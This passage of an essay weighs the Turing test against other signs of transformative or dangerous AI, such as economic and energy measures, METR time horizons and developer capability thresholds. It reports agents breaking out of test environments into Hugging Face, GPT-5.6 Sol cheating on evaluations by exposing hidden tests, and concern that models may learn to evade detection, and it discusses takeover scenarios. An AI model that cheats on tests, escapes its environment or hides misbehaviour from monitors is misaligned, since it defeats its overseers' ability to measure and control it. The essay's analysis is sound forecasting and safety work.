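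A machine can exploit a security flaw without anyone mistaking it for a person. The agents didn't need to seem human to escape attention, either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments.

Neither case comes close to an existential catastrophe, which would require machines with goals that conflict with ours and enough power to overcome us. AISI's result is evidence of growing capability in one field, but the model was following instructions. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that agents can overstep their instructions, though in pursuit of a narrow and temporary aim. Together, the cases show that machines can do serious harm without imitating people, but not that they could take control of the world without doing so. Taking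 control might well require winning over many people, even if none of them thought they were talking to a human.

### An ability nobody used

Defenders of the test can reasonably reply that none of these machines was given the test. The claim that a pass is necessary requires only that such machines *can* pass, and Samotsvety's definition likewise specifies a system "capable of passing". A coding agent that never tries to seem human may still be able to pass.

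The San Diego results support this. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model, so someone who saw only its games with the plain prompt would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't pass. GPT-5 passed the fifteen-minute test, so the newer GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could probably pass a short test too with suitable instructions. The reply therefore succeeds for the short test, because the cases show only that these machines did not use the ability to pass.

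This doesn't help anyone who wants to use the short test as a warning. Every future machine that transforms the economy may well be able to pass, but this necessary condition only rules out dates before the first machine that could pass. For five-minute games, that machine existed by 2025 at the latest, so the condition no longer helps predict when a machine that transforms the economy will arrive.

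For a long test with expert judges, the reply is only a conjecture, because nobody knows whether the models that earn billions or attack networks would pass. If they would fail, Sempere's argument is correct for the kind of test he was writing about. Even if they would pass, customers were already paying for the models and the agents had broken into Hugging Face before anyone found out. In either case, a forecaster who waited for an announced pass would have been late.

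The reply also depends on what "can" includes. GPT-4.5 passed reliably only after people had worked out a better prompt. Other models might need further training instead. If any amount of training counts, a defender can answer every failure by saying the model needed more training. No experiment on a language model could then refute the claim that a pass is necessary, and no experiment could show when a machine was first able to pass.

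### Machines that cannot converse

The reply doesn't apply to some machines, because no prompt could make them pass the test. AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists use it widely, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It outputs the positions of atoms, so it can't answer a judge's questions. DALL-E 2, Sempere's own example, couldn't hold a conversation either, because it answered every request with a picture.

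A machine can be economically valuable without being able to pass the Turing test. The programs that choose which adverts people see on Google and Facebook can't chat, but they help to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, more than OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

Forecasters want to know when machines will transform the whole economy, but a specialised system can only improve the tasks it was built for. If finding the shapes of proteins made up 5% of the cost of developing a drug, a system that did it for free would still leave the other 95%. Cheaper protein structures might also lead to drugs that nobody would otherwise have attempted, so the benefit could exceed the saving, but people would still have to run the trials and make the pills.

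Many specialised systems together could change far more than any one of them. Electricity and the steam engine transformed economies, though neither could pass the Turing test. But people had to adapt them to each new use. The more radical forecasts are about a machine that could learn new jobs by itself, including those that displaced workers move into. AlphaFold can't do this, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that such a machine would be able to pass.

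An AI system could contribute to an existential catastrophe without being able to pass the Turing test. For example, a program that designs molecules could help a malicious person make something extremely harmful, which in the worst case might threaten humanity's survival. But the person would supply the plan and the motive. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that make their own plans and understand what they could gain from power, and a program that only predicts shapes or designs molecules does neither.

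A full counterexample would be a machine that can plan and act across many fields but could not pass for a person under any instructions. Such a machine seems possible, for instance if someone trained it entirely on code, mathematics and simulated environments. But today's most general systems learn from large amounts of human writing, and they learn to talk like people in the process. As long as developers build general systems this way, those systems will probably be able to pass at least a short test.

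## Measures proposed in place of the Turing test

In a comment objecting to forecasting on the adversarial Turing test, aogara suggested forecasting economic impact, existential risk itself, and an existing question about the world's energy use instead. Other people have proposed tests of paid work, measures of how long a task a machine can complete, and thresholds at which a developer should tighten its precautions. None of these requires the machine to seem human. To compare them, a forecaster needs to know what someone would observe and whether it would change before or after the development that matters. It also helps to ask how the observed change could happen without that development, or fail to happen despite it.

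### Economic output and energy use

Growth in output is the obvious measure of economic change, and aogara recommended it for two reasons. Governments already publish it, and it changes every year, so a forecaster can find out early that a forecast is going wrong. The world economy normally grows by about 3% a year, so growth of 30% would be hard to overlook.

Economic output responds late to new technology because firms take years to reorganise around it. aogara expected the economic effects to lag behind the most advanced systems, which may also be the most dangerous ones. If a company used its machines mainly to build better machines, they could become very powerful while economic growth still looked ordinary.

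aogara's other economic measure was AI's share of the inputs to production, or roughly what firms spend on AI as a fraction of all their costs. This could rise earlier than output, since firms pay for machines before they profit from them. But it could also rise in a bubble, when they buy machines that turn out to be of little use, and it could stay low during a real transformation if AI is cheap. Suppose machines took over half of all work at a hundredth of the wage. For every $100 that the work used to cost, people would still receive $50 and the machines would cost 50 cents, so AI's share would be about 1%.

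Matthew Barnett, who also posted the Metaculus question about Kurzweil's bet, chose a physical measure. His Metaculus question *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%* concerns the first year in which the world uses over 30% more energy than in any earlier year. Energy use usually grows by 1 or 2% a year, so ordinary growth will never meet this condition. A recovery from a slump won't meet it either, unless consumption rises more than 30% above the old peak.

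According to aogara, the energy question could register both an AI boom and a machine takeover. A boom would probably need a great deal of power for data centres, factories and robots. If machines instead took control and used the world's mines and power stations for their own ends, they would still need energy. Economic output could collapse while the machines' industry expanded, because it counts goods and services that people and their institutions produce and pay for.

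| Scenario | Output passes 130% of its old peak | Energy use passes 130% of its old peak |
|---|---|---|
| AI boom that needs much more energy | Yes | Yes |
| AI boom in software and services that needs little more | Yes | No |
| Machines take over and expand industry | No | Yes |
| Machines take over without expanding industry | No | No |
| Fast adoption of a cheap new energy source, without AI | Probably not | Yes |

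aogara suggested forecasting both output and energy, because the difference might reveal how likely the forecaster thinks a takeover is. The difference is harder to interpret than that. If someone gives energy a 40% chance of passing the mark by 2060 and output a 30% chance, the ten points are the probability that only energy passes it, minus the probability that only output does. A forecaster who puts the energy-light boom at 5% must therefore put the energy-only scenarios at 15%. A takeover that follows a boom counts in both forecasts and disappears from the difference. aogara also recognised that machines might overpower people without first building much industry, in which case neither measure would move.

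The 30% threshold also excludes some very large changes. Energy use growing by 25% a year for ten years would rise more than ninefold without meeting it. Barnett later treated the energy condition as one of three alternative signs of transformative AI, alongside the same 30% jump in world output and a fall in the human population below one billion. The population condition covers some takeovers that the other two would miss, but it would be met too late to serve as a warning.

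In a copy of the energy question from late 2024, 39 forecasters gave a median date of August 2082, and the middle half of their distribution ran from 2040 to 2196. The Metaculus median for passing the long, informed, adversarial Turing test was May 2029. Different people answered the two questions, almost a year apart, so the half-century gap between the medians isn't any one forecaster's estimate. Still, it suggests that forecasting when a machine will pass for human is very different from forecasting when one will transform world industry.

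### Making a million dollars, or learning a job

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a test in which an AI gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would need to find a product, deal with manufacturers, arrange deliveries and sell to customers. Checking the bank balance is much easier than deciding whether a Turing test judge asked hard enough questions.

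But a bank balance doesn't distinguish skill from luck. Someone who put the whole $100,000 on a fair bet at nine to one would have $1 million one time in ten. Suleyman's test requires a retail business, which rules out simply betting the money, but a business can gamble too, for instance by spending everything on one fashionable product. If a hundred teams did this and only the winners announced their results, the public would see about ten successes and no failures. Three successes in a row would be more convincing, since luck at those odds would produce them only one time in a thousand.

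A capable machine could also fail because it has competitors. The first machine to find a profitable product might make a fortune, but the next thousand with the same ability would drive down the price. A machine that helped every existing shopkeeper could greatly benefit the economy without being able to run a business itself.

A test of whether an AI can make money is somewhat more relevant to danger than a chat is, because Bostrom thought making money was one of the abilities that could help an AI take control. Passing the test would not show what goal the money would serve.

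Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed the "Turing-AGI Test", which lets the judge choose the subject, as in the Turing test, but does not require the machine to imitate a human. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

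Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to fixed benchmarks because developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. In this test, the candidate doesn't know in advance what the job will be. Because the work includes training, the judge can also see whether the machine learns, which a five-minute chat hardly tests.

Ng doesn't say how many jobs a machine must be able to do, and the result depends heavily on that number. A machine that could do 80% of the jobs judges might choose would satisfy a single judge 80% of the time, but it would satisfy all of ten judges choosing independently only 11% of the time. Such a machine would surely transform the economy if it could do 80% of remote jobs, so a test that required it to satisfy every judge could miss the change that forecasters care about. A machine could also pass the test but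 cost too much to use or lack the legal right to do the work, or it could manage any job for a few days but fail over several months.

A pass would probably come before most of the economic effect, so the test is a better early sign than economic growth. Ng also thinks a failure would be useful. In his view, companies redefine AGI to make it sound close, which misleads students choosing a subject and executives deciding where to invest. He expects that seeing every system fall short in a public competition would calm them down.

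### METR's time horizon

Suleyman's and Ng's tests each result in a pass or a failure. METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs to do them. A model with a two-hour time horizon can complete tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish them in ten minutes.

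The researchers first need tasks of very different lengths. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original collection ran from 66 single-step software tasks, which take people between 1 and 30 seconds, to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts them all on one scale. This solves an old problem with benchmarks: models master each one too quickly for it to show a long trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes models going back to 2019.

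The model then attempts the tasks, and the researchers record how often it succeeds at each. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, they fit a logistic curve to the results and read off the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The curve amounts to

odds of success = (H ÷ t)<sup>k</sup>,

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the odds are 1 to 1.

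An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches only on shorter tasks. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a *k* of 1 has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than 10 minutes. However, nobody should trust the curve that far from the success rate at which researchers have plenty of failures to study. An employer who can't easily check the model's work should care about the shorter horizons.

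In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes this complaint about the public reaction to the 50% graph. He also points out that the tasks are all software development, so a long horizon doesn't show that a model can do most of what people do in the same time, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives 50% time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon is lower but has risen at a similar rate, so using it instead would not remove the trend.

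### How the models outgrew the tasks

To locate the 50% point, the researchers need some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Without enough failures, they can estimate a minimum length for the horizon but not how much longer it might be.

METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Lee reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to about fifteen months of progress at one doubling every four months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, the result on a single one can change the estimate a lot. METR could report only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon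 of at least 16 hours.

Marcus replied that there was plenty of room left if one required 80% success. He is right that the 80% point should be easier to measure, because it falls among shorter tasks, which the suite has more of. But at the current rate of doubling, using that threshold would probably extend the suite's usefulness by not much more than a year.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same standard setup. In some submissions it hid code that exposed a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. Figures in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) show that the estimate depended almost entirely on how the researchers counted these attempts.

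| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The usual rule seems right for testing whether the model will do the work as asked, but the cheating also demonstrates skill, which matters to someone worried about what the model can do when it ignores the rules.

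*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Capabilities that a computer can check were still improving exponentially. Models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before, so models can evidently meet that bar without producing a useful design.

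The harder tasks can measure more capable systems, but they need human graders, who are slower and less consistent than automatic checks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Witkin thinks METR's measurements reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. A computer can score all of METR's tasks, which limits how open-ended they can be. The model doesn't have to deal with other agents, rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a mistake. He also objects that the human times come from a small and unrepresentative group.

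Those are good reasons not to take a 16-hour horizon to mean that a model can do two days of an engineer's job. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the trend, because METR gave successive models much the same kind of task, and a constant bias would not produce a 180-fold rise.

The bias may not stay constant. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph imply. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. Naam's evidence is a useful correction, but it covers only a few months, and employees probably assign harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

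The horizon is especially useful for forecasting because it moves early. It rose for years while economic statistics showed little effect. But it could keep rising without the expected effect on the economy if tidy tasks remain easier than real ones. It could also miss a danger that doesn't depend on long tasks, such as thousands of copies of a model each doing something short.

### Forecasting the point of no return

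aogara cared most about existential risk and suggested forecasting it directly, either as the date on which humanity loses control or as an earlier *point of no return*, after which people could no longer prevent the loss. This avoids having to decide whether a particular system is AGI. A catastrophe would count even if the machine that caused it had never met anybody's definition, whereas a forecast that first asks when AGI will arrive and then how dangerous it will be can leave that case out.

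The date of the point of no return is the right thing to forecast, but nobody can observe it in time. People might pass that point without noticing, for instance by letting machines run systems and only later finding that they cannot take back control. If they did notice, there might be nobody left with the power to judge whether the forecast was correct.

Experience also does little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one person gives humanity a 5% chance of losing control each year and another gives it 0.1%. The first estimate implies a 60% chance of ten uneventful years, and the second implies a 99% chance. If those ten years pass uneventfully, the record favours the second person by a factor of only about 1.7, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of 50. A direct forecast is therefore useful mainly because it makes people state how worried they are. To find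 out whether the worry is justified, they need signs that appear earlier.

### Thresholds that developers set

AI companies have defined some of those signs themselves. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a company promises to take specified precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches High, and also during development if it reaches Critical, because a model that dangerous could do harm without being released.

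In *Path to Astra*, a post from September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. It limited the full capability to a small group.

A threshold of this kind can be useful without predicting a catastrophe, provided that a model reaches it before the danger becomes unmanageable and the company then acts. It will sometimes produce false alarms, because a cautious company may classify a model as Critical when it merely can't rule that level out. The classification can also come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the company had not yet classified any of its models as Critical. The threshold also covers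 only the listed dangers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, the year before AI beat champion debaters.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has reached a threshold, as Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), describes it as the point at which Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026, Anthropic said that it didn't believe its models had reached this point, and it gave METR eleven weeks inside the company to examine the claim. METR's best guess was that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

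Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the report as showing that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. The result looks less clear than that. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was, slightly short of two, and METR's range extends well above and below two. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. Still, a measure that can show within weeks that the pace may have doubled is much more useful for preventing a disaster than one that shows a change only when world output jumps.

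All these thresholds measure a model's capabilities and leave out what it would try to do. Two models with identical hacking skills would receive the same classification even if one always stopped when told and the other looked for ways round its restrictions. METR (2026) noted that its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 did not attempt to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour and aims match what people intend.

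GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model's capability classification can miss important behaviour. METR judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, yet it had the highest cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. The cheating is the part of its behaviour that bears most directly on Carlsmith's later premises, which concern systems that seek power in ways nobody intended.

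Adding a count of bad behaviour wouldn't fully solve this problem. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so obvious, and The Decoder quotes its warning that a cleaner record in future models could be more worrying, because they may have "learned to evade detection". A low rate of cheating could mean that a model is honest or that it hides its cheating well. Researchers can only tell which by testing the model where it can't detect that it is being monitored, or by examining its internal workings.

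### The Cambridge proposals

A group of researchers in Cambridge has argued that the date forecasters want and the threshold developers want both make AI progress look too much like movement along a single scale. Much of the debate goes back to a two-day conference in 2025, which the King's E-Lab and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence held at King's College for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. Forward (2025) recalls in *Imitation and Intelligence* that James Manyika of Google set the theme in his keynote by saying, "We've passed the Turing test, now what?"

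The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik told the conference that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only trade-offs. She thinks current AI is good at achieving a set goal but lacks the playful exploration through which children learn cause and effect. Tom Griffiths of Princeton suggested using human limitations to tell people from machines. For example, people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. At least one company is trying to use such quirks to identify humans online.

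On the second day, according to Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, in *From Imitation to Insight*, participants called for a portfolio of tests and five kinds of measurement:

- how a system reaches its answers, judged by its response times and patterns of error
- how efficiently it learns in an unfamiliar environment with limited resources
- whether it can work out causes and plan experiments
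- what it does to people's well-being, autonomy and safety
- how much energy it uses for each capability

One proposal is to study how a machine produces its answers, since, as Block argued, behaviour alone can't settle whether it is intelligent. Another is to test the machine in environments with randomised hidden rules, which would make memorised answers much less useful. Both methods could give results before a system goes on sale, but its effects on well-being would appear only after people had used it, perhaps for years.

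*The next Turing tests*, published in *Science* in August 2026 by Hernandez-Orallo, Collins, Griffiths and four others, made a related case. According to CHIA's summary, it proposes judging AI from three standpoints. *Diversity* concerns whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. *Partnership* concerns whether working with AI makes people more capable over time or leaves them dependent and less skilled. *Systemicity* extends the question to society as a whole, including people who never chose to use the system.

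These standpoints reveal harms that would count as success under the other measures. A tutoring program might raise every pupil's homework marks by doing most of the thinking for them. It would score well in a test of work, and its sales to schools would add to economic output, but it would score poorly as a partner once the pupils sat an exam without help.

A portfolio of measures is much less suited to forecasting. Nobody can bet on the year when AI becomes "empowering" until someone chooses a number to represent it, and people who agree on the number may still disagree about whether the change is good for society. A portfolio also lets a company advertise its best results and play down the rest. Proponents would probably reply that looking for a single date was a mistake, and that seems right for deciding which systems to use in schools and hospitals. But a government deciding when to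 prepare for a possible loss of control still needs some agreed signs to act on.

### What the Turing test still measures

The Turing test directly measures whether people can tell a machine from a person. None of the proposed replacements measures this, and it still matters to anyone concerned with fraud, companionship or rules that require chatbots to identify themselves.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) concludes that researchers should refine the test instead of abandoning it. The paper reports that AI easily deceives people in simple versions of the test, but that a more structured version with two chat windows reveals more. It also regards a suitably adapted test as a potential "ultimate evaluation of general intelligence". That goes too far, because the several days of unfamiliar work that Ng proposes would reveal more about a machine's abilities than another conversation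 would.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defends Turing's idea but not the contests based on it. It argues that pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never planned to run practical Turing tests and valued Turing's proposal as a statement of what AI was trying to achieve. On this view, the test has already served as an early warning. It did get people to think about capable machines decades before anyone could build one, but that is different from detecting when such machines exist.

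A more modest use of the Turing test is to track whether machines are getting better at posing as people. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a version with several humans and several machines, and calls for continuous evaluation that is closer to how people meet AI in practice. A series of such trials could measure this progress if the organisers kept the length of the games and the choice of human witnesses the same. They would also have to report how often judges mistake people for machines, because a more suspicious public would catch more machines but also wrongly accuse more people.

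The organisers could then train half of the judges in the tactics that worked in San Diego, such as typing something strange, and compare them with the rest. If the trained judges did much better, schools and banks could usefully teach the same tactics. The machines' win rate might fall from one year to the next even as the machines improved, because people had learned what to look for.
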